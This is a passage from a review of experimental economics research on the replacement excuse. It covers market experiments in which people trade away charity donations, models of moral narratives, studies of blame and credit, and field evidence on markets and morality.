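When the limit on trades is lifted, selection and the replacement excuse can both operate, but they produce different patterns in the data. Under selection, a few unscrupulous people make most of the harmful trades. If people use the replacement excuse, even those who would refuse to trade when alone take part.

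### Five buyers, five sellers and shrinking gains

Ziegler and colleagues ran their main experiment in Amsterdam in autumn 2019 with 381 participants, who were 21 years old on average. Everyone began by filling in the price lists for vaccine donations alone. On average, they wanted €1.42 to cancel a donation worth €1.50. They filled in the same lists again at the end. What they did in between depended on the treatment:

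- In the individual treatment, 81 people filled in the lists four more times.
- In SINGLE, each trader could trade one item per period, so a market could make five trades.
- In MULTI, each trader could trade three items, so a market could make fifteen.
- In FULL, a market could also make fifteen trades, but any trader could take part in all of them.

Each market treatment had 100 people in ten separate markets of five buyers and five sellers. They traded for four periods. Every trade cancelled one €1.50 donation, and an on-screen message reminded them of this each time. All the markets had made every possible trade in a practice period without a victim, so if any trades were missing later, the harm was probably the reason.

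The gains from trade shrank as a period went on. In SINGLE, the first buyer and seller to trade shared €3.80, and the following pairs shared €2.40, €0.60, €0.40 and €0.20. In MULTI and FULL, each of these amounts applied to three trades in a row. Only the first 40 percent of trades earned the traders more than they cost UNICEF, but purely selfish traders would make every trade.

At any given moment, everyone faced the same amounts regardless of how much they had already traded, so any trader could replace any other equally well. Buyers and sellers took turns making offers, with 14 seconds per turn. If several people wanted the same trade on the same terms, the computer picked one at random. This let Ziegler and colleagues see everyone who was willing to trade, whereas in an ordinary double auction they would have seen only the fastest.

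### Nearly every possible trade

| Treatment | Trades made, as a share of the selfish prediction | People who tried to make the least profitable trades |
|---|---|---|
| SINGLE | 75.5% | 16% |
| MULTI | 78.3% | 32% |
| FULL | 99% | 83% |

SINGLE and MULTI did not differ significantly in the share of trades made, so being able to trade several items does not by itself seem to increase the harm. In FULL, where everyone could replace everyone else, traders made almost every possible trade. The last three trades in a period cost UNICEF €4.50 and earned the traders a total of 60 cents.

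The figures in the right-hand column exaggerate the difference in willingness. In SINGLE, four trades used up four buyers and four sellers, so at most two of the ten people could try to make the fifth. In MULTI, at most six could try to make the thirteenth. Many markets also stopped before they got that far. In FULL, all ten people could try every time.

A comparison within FULL avoids this problem. In its market, 83 percent of people tried to make a trade that left two people 20 cents to share, but only 9 percent of the same people were willing to cancel a donation for 20 cents when they decided alone. They had more opportunities in the market, so some may have given in just once. Such wavering is unlikely to explain so large a gap, since the prices people named alone at the start and at the end had a correlation of 0.90 across all treatments.

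Ziegler and colleagues call this a complete erosion of morals, meaning that the markets traded about as much as selfish traders would have. *If I don't do it someone else will* (2024), a post on the blog Market Designer, describes the result more neutrally, saying that people are more willing to ignore harm to others when they have little effect on the quantity traded. It notes that Ziegler and colleagues interpret this as a moral question. The neutral description is safer, because someone who cares only about consequences has no reason to refuse a trade when refusing achieves nothing.

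### Single-unit markets again

The experiment also provides new evidence on the dispute over the mouse market, because people in the individual treatment decided as many times as the traders did. Ziegler and colleagues counted everyone who cancelled a donation for €1.50 or less:

| | Deciding alone | SINGLE |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 49.4% | 62.0% |
| At least once in four periods | 59.3% | 89.0% |

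The difference is marginally significant in the first period and clear over four periods. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that single-unit markets partially erode morals, whereas Bartling and colleagues found no significant effect once repetition was equal.

Bartling and colleagues had pairs bargain without rivals, while SINGLE had five people on each side, so competition may be responsible. Bartling and colleagues also gave each person who decided alone a partner who shared the money. Ziegler and colleagues did not, and a trader in SINGLE may have agreed partly to please the other trader. In the 2022 version of their paper, Ziegler and colleagues defend leaving out the partner by arguing that people have clearer views about a simple choice between their own gain and a victim. Falk and Szech had found no sign that a partner's earnings made people more willing to let a mouse die.

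Counting over four periods also makes a finding of erosion more likely, because traders received several offers in each period and needed to give in only once, while people deciding alone filled in each list once per period. Ziegler and colleagues did not preregister this comparison. The evidence for erosion in single-unit markets is therefore stronger than it was after Bartling and colleagues' study, but much weaker than the evidence that replaceability increases harmful trade.

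### Could a few unscrupulous traders have done it?

Scruples made surprisingly little difference in FULL. Ziegler and colleagues split each market's members in half by the prices they had named on their own. In the less scrupulous half, 94 percent tried to make the least profitable trades, as did 72 percent of the more scrupulous half.

A rough calculation also suggests that selection alone could not have produced this result. If each person has a 9 percent chance of accepting 20 cents, the chance that at least one of five sellers accepts is 1 − 0.91⁵, or 38 percent. The chance that at least one seller and at least one buyer both accept is 0.38 × 0.38, or about 14 percent. Most markets should therefore have stopped before the last trades. The true chance is probably higher, because participants minded cancelling the first donation more than later ones, but it would have to be far higher to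 explain why 99 percent of possible trades took place.

Ziegler and colleagues then tested selection directly. In 2021 and 2022, they recruited new participants and sorted them by the prices they had each named on their own. Some markets contained only people from the middle half, who knew that the others were like them. Other markets combined people from the most and least scrupulous quarters. All the markets followed the rules of FULL.

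| Market | Share of possible trades made |
|---|---|
| FULL, unsorted | 99.0% |
| Middle half only | 99.8% |
| Most and least scrupulous quarters | 100% |

Nearly all of the few people who would cancel a donation for 20 cents when alone should be in the least scrupulous quarter. The markets without that quarter still made practically every trade, so unscrupulous traders were not necessary for that much trading. Since all three kinds of market made all or nearly all possible trades, the comparison can't show how much selection would matter among people who rejected the replacement excuse.

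Ziegler and colleagues doubt that dissolving Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, will solve the opioid crisis, because other firms can take its place. They suggest limiting how much each trader can sell, so that each refusal to trade would again affect the outcome. Tradable permits could have the opposite effect, because a firm that declines to buy a permit leaves it for another firm.

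Individual limits work this way only if their total does not exceed demand. Otherwise, some traders have spare capacity and can replace anyone who refuses to trade. MULTI met this condition exactly. Only 40 percent of the possible trades earned the traders more than they cost the charity, but traders still made almost twice that many.

Real firms are also harder to replace than the traders in FULL, who all had the same costs and unlimited capacity. A manufacturer may need a new factory before it can take over a rival's customers. Ziegler and colleagues also tested a double auction in which traders had different costs, but they limited replacement to about the level in MULTI and found similar erosion.

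### What traders expected of one another

If traders use the replacement excuse, they should be more willing to trade when they expect others to trade in their place. Ziegler and colleagues repeated MULTI and FULL and stopped the market at several points to ask how many other people would try to make the next trade. A correct answer earned €1.50.

People in FULL expected significantly more others to be active than people in MULTI did, and they were right. A separate group of 41 spectators, who saw the same screens but could not trade, gave similar estimates. Traders therefore do not seem to have exaggerated how selfish others were to justify themselves.

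People were also more likely to trade when they expected more others to be active, by about 7 percentage points per additional person in FULL and about 5 in MULTI. A trader who withdrew in MULTI reduced the number of trades the market could make, so the link should have been much weaker there if the excuse alone had produced it. Another possible explanation is that selfish people expect others to be selfish too.

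To rule this out, Ziegler and colleagues changed people's expectations in a 2023 experiment with 200 participants. Everyone traded under the rules of FULL. Just before the thirteenth trade, some learned that an average of 8.5 people had been active at this point in an earlier session, while others learned of a session in which nobody had been active.

| Information about an earlier session | Number of others expected to be active | People making the first offers who were active |
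|---|---|---|
| Many active | 7.3 | 70% |
| Nobody active | 3.6 | 44% |

Because the computer assigned the information at random, this experiment shows that expectations influence behavior. It is weaker evidence on why. Someone who hears that nobody else traded learns that she is hard to replace, but also that others apparently thought trading was wrong. In the decision rule, the information may both lower r, the chance of replacement, and raise D, the discomfort of doing the act oneself. Conformity alone would produce the same pattern.

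Ziegler and colleagues also asked traders more directly about the belief the replacement excuse relies on, by having them estimate the probability that the next trade depended on them. The answers had practically no correlation with the number of others whom traders expected to be active, and they did not reproduce the link between expectations and choices. Traders earned nothing for accuracy on this question, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect it was too demanding for people who were busy trading.

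The gap between MULTI and FULL therefore remains the best evidence for the replacement excuse. In the main experiment, the two differed only in the limit on each person's trades, so conformity is very unlikely to have started the gap, though it could have widened it.

### Trading against the norm

After the last price lists, Ziegler and colleagues used Krupka and Weber's method to measure the norm about earning €1 by cancelling a €1.50 donation. Of 1,022 people, 841 called it inappropriate when someone decides alone. They judged it somewhat less harshly in a market but, on average, still considered it inappropriate.

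Ratings of the market trade did not differ significantly between SINGLE, MULTI and FULL. People in FULL thus made almost every possible trade even though they recognised a norm against it similar to the one recognised in MULTI. Some participants were upset by what they had seen, and one wrote that "my faith in humanity has taken a giant blow".

The ratings may not capture how people judge a trade that would have happened anyway. In the scenario that Ziegler and colleagues quote, a person accepts an offer worth €1, but the scenario doesn't say whether somebody else would have accepted it. Participants may condemn that person and still think it acceptable to take the last 20 cents when nine others are trying to get them. If so, the traders in FULL were following a norm that the ratings did not cover, although they broke the one that Ziegler and colleagues measured.

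### After the market closed

The final price lists tested whether people who had traded cared less once they were alone again. The mouse experiment could not test this. The average payment people wanted for cancelling a donation fell by 20.5 cents after FULL and 19.8 cents after MULTI, in each case about a seventh of the initial average. It fell only slightly after SINGLE and after the repeated individual choices.

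Replaceability probably didn't cause the decline, because it was as large after MULTI as after FULL. People from both treatments also believed that others cared less about the donations than they really did. They had watched others trade freely and apparently took this as a sign of what those people valued. If such mistaken beliefs weaken people's own scruples, a market in which anyone can be replaced could do harm beyond the trades. But participants filled in these lists in the same session, so the decline may have been short-lived.

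### Buyers who arrive one after another

Miguel Abellán studied the replacement excuse among consumers in *If I don't buy it, someone else will*. In his market, a seller sets the price of a product that harms a third party if someone buys it. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each can buy only if all earlier buyers have refused. The market has one, two or four possible buyers, depending on the treatment, and runs for 24 rounds.

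This design can mislead in the same way as the mouse groups. If every buyer has a 50 percent chance of buying, harm occurs in 50 percent of rounds with one buyer, 75 percent with two and 94 percent with four, even though nobody has become less moral. Individual buyers' behavior is therefore the useful evidence. With four buyers, the first has an 87.5 percent chance of being replaced if she refuses, while the fourth cannot be replaced. If buyers know their position and use the replacement excuse, the first should be more likely to buy than the last.

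According to Leuphana's *Miguel Abellán wins the Michael Schuhen Prize* (2024), Abellán found that customers make morally questionable purchases if they assume that someone else would make them anyway. The university gives no figures, so the size and certainty of the effect are unclear. Abellán also explains that people are guided by what they think others are doing, which is closer to conformity than to the replacement excuse. His result is in the same direction as that of Ziegler and colleagues, but it adds little evidence until the data can be compared.

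### Why the results on norms conflict

Ziegler and colleagues found that people used the replacement excuse despite a norm against the act, whereas Bartling and Özdemir had reported in 2017 that such a norm stops people from using it.

| Study | Harm | Norm against the act | Replaceability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Özdemir | Lost donation for leprosy surgery, where a norm applied | Present in some situations, absent in others | Another participant could act instead | 2017: no use of the excuse where a norm existed; 2023: data "consistent with the possibility" that a norm limits it |
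| Falk and colleagues | Death of mice, or lost donation for children with cancer | Not measured | One selfish member of eight was enough to cause the harm | Share choosing harm rose by 13 points (mice) and 19 points (donation) |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Lost donations for measles vaccine | Present, and similar in all markets | In FULL, anyone could make every trade | Trades rose from 78% to 99% of the maximum |

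The more cautious wording that Bartling and Özdemir adopted in 2023 removes part of the conflict. A norm may limit the excuse in some situations but not in others, and the task is then to find out how these situations differ.

People don't need to be trading to use the replacement excuse, since Falk and colleagues found it in groups that bought and sold nothing. Repetition may strengthen the excuse, but it isn't necessary either. In 2017, Falk and Szech reported that the effect in these groups grew when people played again, but it was already present in the first round. Traders in FULL had dozens of opportunities to give in, but traders in MULTI had just as many periods.

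The norms may also have differed in strength. Participants agreed less about the vaccines than about the leprosy surgery, and a €1.50 donation matters less than an operation. The norm against cancelling vaccine donations must have restrained people very little. If replacement is practically certain, someone who trades for a share of 20 cents has a D of less than 20 cents, and 83 percent of the people in FULL tried to make such a trade. The norm against giving up surgery could be many times stronger, but no experiment has compared the two.

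A simpler explanation is that replacement was more certain in some experiments than in others. In FULL, people could see others competing for every trade. In Falk and colleagues' sequential groups, nearly everyone who knew that the donation was already lost took the money. If replacement is only possible, people may refuse because the expected harm is still large, whether or not they care about any norm.

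This explanation fits all three studies, but it depends on what Bartling and Özdemir's participants believed about their chance of being replaced. To test it against the norm explanation, researchers could run FULL with donations for leprosy surgery and ask people to rate a trade that someone else would certainly have made. If most participants still refused to trade, the norm would be the better explanation. If they traded as readily as they did with vaccines, even a nearly unanimous norm would do little to prevent trade once replacement is certain.

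## Justifications offered to oneself and to others, 2015 to 2026

The traders in Ziegler and colleagues' FULL markets could see that others would take their place. Outside the laboratory, people often say that someone else would do it if they didn't, without knowing whether this is true. Some researchers have therefore studied whether hearing this excuse changes behaviour and whether observers accept it.

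### How a reason changes behaviour

In *Narratives, Imperatives and Moral Reasoning* (2018), the economists Bénabou, Falk and Tirole model moral narratives, which are reasons or stories that make a selfish act seem acceptable or a generous one seem required. An excuse can play down the harm, exaggerate the cost of behaving well or suggest, as the replacement excuse does, that the person's choice makes no difference. People in the model care about others to different degrees, and they also want to look caring, both to others and to themselves. In simplified form, a person behaves well if

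ve + μΔ > c

Here v is her concern for others, e is the good she expects to do, and c is what she gives up to do it. Δ is how much better she looks if she behaves well, and μ is how much she cares about looking good. In the decision rule used so far, ve corresponds to the expected harm, a(1 − r)H, and μΔ is one part of D.

An invented example shows how an excuse works in this model. Taking some money pays 10 and harms a third party. Half the population counts that harm as a loss of 8, and the other half doesn't care about it. A reputation for caring is worth 6, and a reputation for not caring is worth nothing. A caring person refuses the money because refusing is worth 8 + 6 = 14 to her, more than the 10 she gives up. An uncaring person takes it because refusing would be worth only 6.

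Now everyone hears and believes that a refusal has only a one-in-four chance of preventing the harm. Refusing is worth at most 8 to a caring person, 2 for the chance of preventing harm and 6 for her reputation, so she takes the money too. When everyone takes it, observers can't tell who cares and can only assume that each person is average. That reputation is worth 3, so taking the money lowers her reputation by 3 instead of 6. The excuse has reduced both her concern about the consequences and her fear of looking bad.

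If she is the only one who has heard the excuse, she still takes the money, but observers conclude that she doesn't care. She can raise the value of her reputation from 0 to 3 by telling them the excuse. People who profit from a harmful act therefore have a reason to pass excuses on. People who suffer from the act and aren't tempted to commit it have a reason to spread arguments against it. Excuses should spread most easily among people who all profit from the same act and rarely talk to anyone else.

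Bénabou, Falk and Tirole also consider imperatives, which are a moral authority's instructions on how to behave. An imperative such as "don't sell" does not mention consequences, so learning that a rival would sell doesn't give anyone a reason to abandon it.

Foerster and van der Weele developed a similar model in 2018 and tested it in a companion paper. In the model, two people who care about their image tell each other how much good a contribution to a common project would do, then decide whether to contribute. Someone who wants the other to contribute has a reason to exaggerate the good, while someone who plans to contribute nothing has a reason to play it down. The same person can have both motives, so what people say about the harm in their own line of work is weak evidence of what they believe.

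### When an excuse backfires

In *The differential effect of narratives on prosocial behavior*, Hillenbrand and Verrina (2018) tested how people react to other people's reasons. They had 280 participants in Bonn divide 10 euros between themselves and a stranger. A week earlier, they had measured how much weight each participant gave to another person's earnings. One group read two reasons for sharing equally, another read two reasons for keeping everything, and a third read none. Earlier participants had written these reasons to explain their own choices. All three groups also saw how people had divided the money in past experiments, so the reasons gave them no new information about what was common.

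Participants who read no reasons gave 2.76 euros on average. Those who read reasons for sharing gave 3.23 euros, a marginally significant increase, and those who read reasons for keeping the money gave 2.78 euros. After reading reasons for keeping the money, very generous participants gave less, as the model predicts, but selfish participants gave more. For the most common selfish type, the estimated increase was about 2 euros, almost as large as after reading reasons for sharing. Actual payments changed by less than these estimates because the statistical method treats some people who gave nothing as if they would have liked to give less than nothing.

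Hillenbrand and Verrina think that participants compared themselves with the person who had written the reason. A selfish person who reads a shabby excuse can feel morally better than whoever wrote it by giving a euro or two. Hillenbrand and Verrina also considered whether any moral argument reminds people that the choice is a moral one, but that would not explain why generous people gave less.

The subgroups were small, and the reduction among generous participants was significant in only some analyses. Nobody in this game could be replaced either. Still, a sales manager who tells his staff that competitors would sell the product anyway may persuade the most scrupulous of them and put off some of the others.

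### An unrelated good deed as an excuse

An excuse can be unrelated to the harm. In *A little good is good enough*, Engel and Szech (2020) gave 100 participants in Karlsruhe a series of choices between two towels. One towel had a certificate from the Fair Wear Foundation, which monitors safety and pay in factories that sew textiles. The other had no certificate but came with 25 cents to 12 euros in cash. Both towels were conventional cotton for half of the participants and organic cotton for the other half. The instructions explained that growing cotton and sewing towels are separate steps, often in different countries.

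People choosing between conventional towels gave up an average of 5.73 euros for the certificate, while those choosing between organic towels gave up 4.00 euros. Organic cotton does nothing for the workers who sew the towel, so the harm and the chance of preventing it were the same for both groups. Engel and Szech attribute the gap to moral licensing, which would lower D. About half an hour later, they asked everyone to donate their 2-euro attendance fee to refugees. In the conventional group 72 percent agreed, compared with 56 percent in the organic group, but the margin of error for this difference is about 19 percentage points.

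Engel and Szech had assigned the type of cotton at random without drawing attention to this. In a later version with 99 new participants, they made the assignment visible with coloured cards and a coin toss. The organic group then gave up 5.49 euros for the certificate and the conventional group 4.86, an insignificant difference in the opposite direction. The cotton's effect changed by about 2.40 euros between the two versions, with a margin of error of roughly 1.70, so the visible coin toss probably mattered. People apparently took credit for the cotton when they weren't shown that it had been assigned by chance.

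This also makes it less likely that there is a more innocent explanation, namely that customers value a second ethical feature less than the first. If that were the reason, they would pay less for the certificate on an organic towel whether or not they had watched the coin toss.

Engel and Szech also paid 100 outsiders to guess how much participants would give up for the certificate. The outsiders guessed an average of 4.33 euros for conventional towels and 4.39 for organic ones, so they did not foresee the effect. A company that advertises one good deed may weaken its customers' interest in its other practices without anyone noticing.

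### An experiment that changes only the words

Where Ziegler and colleagues had changed the rules of the market, Danzer and Holzmann changed only the text that people read and kept the choices and payments the same. They surveyed 2,369 people in Germany in early 2025 and gave each of them three choices:

- a flight from Munich to Paris for €85, with emissions of 180 kg of CO2, or a train journey for €110, with 24 kg
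- a standard cotton T-shirt for €10, with 7 kg, or an organic one for €13, with 3.8 kg
- a kilo of apples from New Zealand for €3.75, with 0.8 kg, or from Germany for €4.50, with 0.3 kg

The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the participants and carried out one of each person's choices. If the person had picked the cheaper product, they received the price difference in cash. If they had picked the cleaner one, the researchers instead paid a climate charity to cut emissions by the difference between the two products.

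The control group of 577 people read only the basic description. An information group of 617 also read neutral facts, for example that seats were still available, both the flight and the train would definitely run, and other people faced the same decision. Another 577 people read these facts and the replacement excuse, which for the flight was that it "will take place anyway" and someone else might take it instead. The last 598 read the facts and a "waste excuse", which was that the flight would take place anyway and a seat might remain empty. For T-shirts and apples, the excuses were that the product was already made or in the shop, and that someone else might buy it (replacement) or it might be thrown away (waste).

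The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each group chose the cheaper, dirtier product than the control group did. Danzer and Holzmann adjusted these figures for differences between the groups in education, politics and other characteristics.

| Dirtier choice | Control group | Facts only | Facts and replacement excuse | Facts and waste excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 29% | +3.4 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
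| Standard T-shirt | 36% | +3.8 | +5.4 | +11.5 |
| Apples from New Zealand | 22% | −0.9 | +0.9 | +7.9 |

Compared with the control group, the replacement excuse had a significant effect on flights and a marginally significant one on T-shirts, but no clear effect on apples. The waste excuse had a significant effect on all three. The neutral facts alone had no significant effect. Danzer and Holzmann conclude that both excuses lead to more selfish choices.

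The data do not fully support this conclusion for the replacement excuse. People who read the excuse had also read the facts, so its effect is the difference between their choices and those of the information group. That difference is 2.1 percentage points for flights, 1.6 for T-shirts and 1.8 for apples, each with a margin of error of about 5 points. Averaging the three choices still leaves a margin of at least 3 points, so the excuse may have had a small effect or none. For the waste excuse, the same differences are 8.7, 7.7 and 8.8 points, too large to be due to chance alone.

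The facts mentioned that other people could buy the product, so they may already have suggested the replacement excuse. If so, spelling it out would add little. Separating the effect of the excuse from the effect of the facts would require neutral facts that do not mention other buyers.

Replacement also happened only in the story that participants read. If someone chose the train, the charity received its money and nobody else could undo that. The excuse was therefore false about the choice's real consequences, so any effect it had came from how people felt about the choice or from their confusing the story with the payment.

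The waste excuse plausibly worked better because refusing a seat that would otherwise stay empty seems to waste it without helping the climate. Flying can then even feel like the responsible choice. If someone else would take the seat, refusing wastes nothing. In the long run, though, the waste excuse is the weaker argument, because airlines cut flights when seats stay empty. They have no such reason to cut flights when another passenger takes the seat.

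In Danzer and Holzmann's study, the average guess of how many people would choose the flight was 6 percentage points higher among participants who read the waste excuse than in the control group. Danzer and Holzmann had expected it to be lower, because an empty seat suggests low demand. Participants who read the excuse may have adjusted their beliefs to make their own choice look more normal. Participants in all groups overestimated how selfish others were. On average, they thought that 53 percent would choose the flight, but only 35 percent did.

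These results come from a preliminary draft that Danzer and Holzmann completed three weeks after the main survey closed. In December 2025, they updated their entry in a public registry of experiments, which still listed the project as in development and due to close at the end of 2026.

### Do replaceable people deserve less credit?

An excuse protects someone's reputation only if other people accept it. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, studied how observers judge people who could have been replaced. Participants read about a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor who had built a ship together. Each had done an equal share, but their village might have three other carpenters and only one other tailor. Participants rated each person's responsibility for the ship from 0 to 100.

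Wu and Gerstenberg predicted that ratings would fall as the chance of finding a replacement rose. If n other carpenters were each available with probability p, that chance is

r = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With three carpenters who are each available 25 percent of the time, r is 58 percent. If each is available 75 percent of the time, r is 98 percent. This is the same r as in the decision rule, but here observers use it to judge someone else.

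The ratings followed the prediction closely. The first extra carpenter lowered them most, and each further one had a smaller effect. In a second experiment, a craftsperson with four busy colleagues got an average rating of 69.5, while one with four readily available colleagues got 63.3, so participants considered the colleagues' availability as well as their number. But the effects were small compared with the full scale. The estimates from the first experiment imply a rating of about 88 for a person nobody could replace and about 60 for someone certain to be replaced. Of the 50 people who judged craftspeople in that experiment, 18 gave ratings that were best described as unaffected by replaceability.

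Wu and Gerstenberg expect blame to work the same way, but they tested only good outcomes. They cite the mouse experiment in support, although sellers in its larger market were hardly more willing to let a mouse die than sellers who faced a single buyer. Participants also judged the parts of a machine much as they judged the craftspeople. Nobody thinks a broken gear has behaved badly, so this similarity suggests that participants were thinking about causes rather than guilt.

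### Blame for votes that change nothing

Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2015) studied blame for a harmful decision in an experiment with real money. Three people voted one after another on how to divide 30 points among themselves and three recipients, and two votes decided the outcome. The fair division gave everyone 5 points, while the selfish one gave each voter 9 and each recipient 1. Recipients could then pay one point to deduct up to seven points in total from the voters.

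Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, repeated the experiment with 270 people in Hamburg but made several changes. One of the two divisions was preselected on the voting screen, and in some sessions school grades decided who became a voter. Recipients responded to actual votes, whereas in 2015 they had stated in advance how they would respond to every possible sequence of votes.

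The table shows the average number of points that recipients took from the first, second and third voter when the selfish division won:

| Votes in order | 2015 study | Kraus |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, selfish, selfish | 1.50, 1.85, 0.86 | 1.33, 1.00, 0.87 |
| Selfish, selfish, fair | 1.86, 1.92, 0.26 | 2.00, 2.02, 0.09 |
| Selfish, fair, selfish | 1.68, 0.07, 2.39 | 2.67, 0.13, 2.01 |
| Fair, selfish, selfish | 0.11, 1.83, 2.33 | 0.00, 2.64, 1.58 |

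The third voter provides the best test of whether observers accept the replacement excuse. In the top row, the selfish division has already won before he votes, so he can truthfully say his vote changed nothing. In the bottom two rows, his vote decides the outcome. Recipients in the 2015 study took about 2.4 points from him when his selfish vote was decisive and 0.86 when it wasn't. In Kraus's experiment, they took between 1.6 and 2 points when it was decisive and 0.87 when it wasn't.

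But recipients did not excuse the third voter completely. A third voter who made the fair choice after the result was settled lost only 0.26 points in 2015 and 0.09 in Hamburg. Recipients therefore punished a selfish vote that had no effect about three times as heavily as a fair one in 2015 and about ten times as heavily in Hamburg. They may also have reduced the punishment for a selfish vote that had no effect by less than it appears. In the top row, they could spread at most seven points over three selfish voters rather than two, so each may have been punished less for that reason alone.

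Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy's main finding was that recipients most heavily punished the voter who settled the result. In Kraus's Hamburg experiment, the first person to vote selfishly lost an average of 2.30 points, compared with 1.82 for the voter who settled the result. Kraus concludes that the original finding depends on details of the experiment. She changed several of these at once and did not preregister her hypotheses, so it's hard to tell which change mattered. When she held the other motives constant, casting the deciding vote still added almost one point of punishment. Kraus also reports that Bhatia and colleagues confirmed the original result in larger groups in 2024.

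This disagreement has little bearing on the replacement excuse. When exactly two of the three people vote selfishly, the selfish division needs both votes, so neither voter can say that it would have won anyway. The two studies differ only on which voter deserves more blame. If the Hamburg result holds up, the first firm to enter a harmful business can expect more blame than those that follow, even if its entry alone would not have caused the harm.

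### Letting the market decide

Powerful people can also avoid blame by leaving an unpleasant decision to competition. *Delegating Responsibility to the Market*, an early draft by Bartling, Grieder and Zehnder (2013), reports a test of this with 619 people in Frankfurt. One player had 90 points and two others had 10 each. The rich player could give one of the poor players up to 40 points, either by setting the amount herself or by holding an auction. In the auction, the offer started at zero and rose by one point per second until one of the poor players accepted it. Afterwards, a poor player could destroy up to 50 of the others' points, giving up a tenth of a point for each one destroyed.

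Poor players destroyed about 5.5 fewer of the rich player's points when a transfer came from an auction than when she had chosen the same amount herself. Without an auction, they destroyed around 19 points when she gave nothing. The reduction persisted when the rich player wrote the first ten offers herself, when both poor players had an equal chance of a direct transfer, and when a third bidder joined the auction.

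Bartling and colleagues conclude that people can delegate responsibility for an unfavourable outcome to the market. However, the poor players may have had good reason to be lenient. A rich player who sets the transfer at 2 points shows that she wants to give 2 points, whereas one who holds an auction lets the others wait for a better offer. Auctions also led to higher transfers, averaging 9.4 points compared with 4.5 when rich players decided alone. But the poor players remained more lenient after an auction even when they could see the rich player's own list of offers, so they were probably not judging only her intentions.

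Some of the blame shifted to the rival bidder, who lost about 1.2 points more after an auction than after a direct transfer. A bidder who accepted 3 points could use the replacement excuse that the other would otherwise have accepted 4. The rival did not fully accept this excuse, although he might well have done the same a second later.

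## Evidence from outside the laboratory, 2010 to 2026

In most of the experiments so far, students or online volunteers made unfamiliar choices for small sums in a single session. Outside the laboratory, people trade all their lives, and a firm that refuses to do harm may lose its customers.

Researchers can run a standard experiment where people live, which lets them compare very different societies in the same situation but can't show why the societies differ. In a field experiment, they randomly change something in a real workplace or market. This can establish causes when the stakes are real. They can also study records of what firms did. The harm in those records is real and often large, but firms with many rivals usually differ from other firms in other ways, so it is hard to tell whether competition caused the harm.

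### Fairness towards strangers

Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, ran three games with 2,148 people from 15 populations, including foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and wage workers in Ghana and Missouri. In the dictator game, people divided a day's local wage with a stranger. In another game, the stranger could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, and in the third, an observer could pay to fine the person who made the offer. Henrich and colleagues measured exposure to markets by the share of calories a household bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. This share ranged from zero among the Hadza of Tanzania to 100 percent in Accra and Missouri.

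People in communities that bought more of their food made fairer offers. Offers were 2 to 3.4 points higher, depending on the game, for each additional 20 percentage points of calories that were bought. Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain this, because the link stayed the same when Henrich and colleagues controlled for how readily each population punished low offers.

Average offers in the dictator game ranged from 26 to 47 percent of the money across the 15 communities, and exposure to markets accounts for about half of the variation between these averages. But market exposure, religion, income, education and several other factors together explain only a tenth of the variation in what individual dictators gave. The link between markets and larger offers may also exist because communities with fair customs attracted traders.

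Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023), in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, compared neighbours instead of distant societies. They studied 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland, where some residents take part in the market economy and others live by traditional subsistence. To test honesty, they asked participants to roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. In some versions, a high report cost another person money, either a fellow villager or an outsider.

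According to Lund University, people in the market economy behaved more morally than people in the subsistence economy and discriminated less between their own community and outsiders. Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022) adds that people in the subsistence economy cheated less when the victim was a fellow villager, but not when the victim was an outsider. Private die rolls reveal only how honest a group is on average, so the post goes too far in concluding that market participants are honest and traditional people cheat. Comparing neighbours rules out differences between villages as an explanation, but people who follow rules may find it easier to get and keep a paid job.

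In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke (2023) studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Helpfulness, trust, moral rules that apply to everyone, and feelings such as guilt and shame were more prominent in the stories of groups that used money and traded with other communities. Enke also looked at groups near historical trade routes or in ecologically diverse areas, where neighbours probably had different goods to exchange, because a group's morals are unlikely to have created these conditions. From this, he infers that markets partly shaped morality (abstract quoted in MindBlog, *Market exposure and human morality*, 2023), but he calls the evidence tentative. Trade routes also bring missionaries and soldiers, and folklore shows what people told stories about, not how they behaved.

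These findings may not apply to rich countries. *Markets and Morality*, a study of how economic experience affects moral beliefs and behaviour, reports no significant effects on donations or attitudes towards outsiders in higher-income countries.

### Why fairness and moral erosion can coexist

Henrich and colleagues measured fairness towards a partner. Trade rewards this fairness, because a merchant who cheats customers may lose them, but it does not reward sparing a third party who buys nothing. In the smaller mouse market, most buyers and sellers treated each other fairly, splitting the money equally, while agreeing to let a mouse die. The Greenland experiment provides better evidence on harm to third parties, since a false report could cost an outsider money.

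The comparisons also differ. Henrich and colleagues put people with different histories in the same situation, whereas the market experiments put similar people in different situations. An invented example using the decision rule shows how both results can hold:

| Person | Concern for the victim (aH) | Aversion to doing the act (D) | Reservation price alone | Reservation price if replacement is 90% likely |
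|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little experience of markets | 12 | 3 | 15 | 4.2 |
| Long experience of markets | 24 | 4 | 28 | 6.4 |

The person with long experience of markets demands more in both situations, but for a gain of 10, both people refuse when they decide alone and accept when someone else is likely to replace them. A lifetime of trading could therefore make people more considerate, while a particular market could still lead them to do harm. In an essay for Evonomics, Henrich similarly concludes that the thinkers who praised commerce and those who condemned it were both partly right. Running Ziegler and colleagues' FULL market in the Greenland villages would test this possibility directly, because the same people would show both their general honesty and their response to being replaceable.

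### Garages that compete for customers

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle emission tests from 11,423 facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Most of the facilities were private garages that also did repairs. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't compete by charging less, but they could attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

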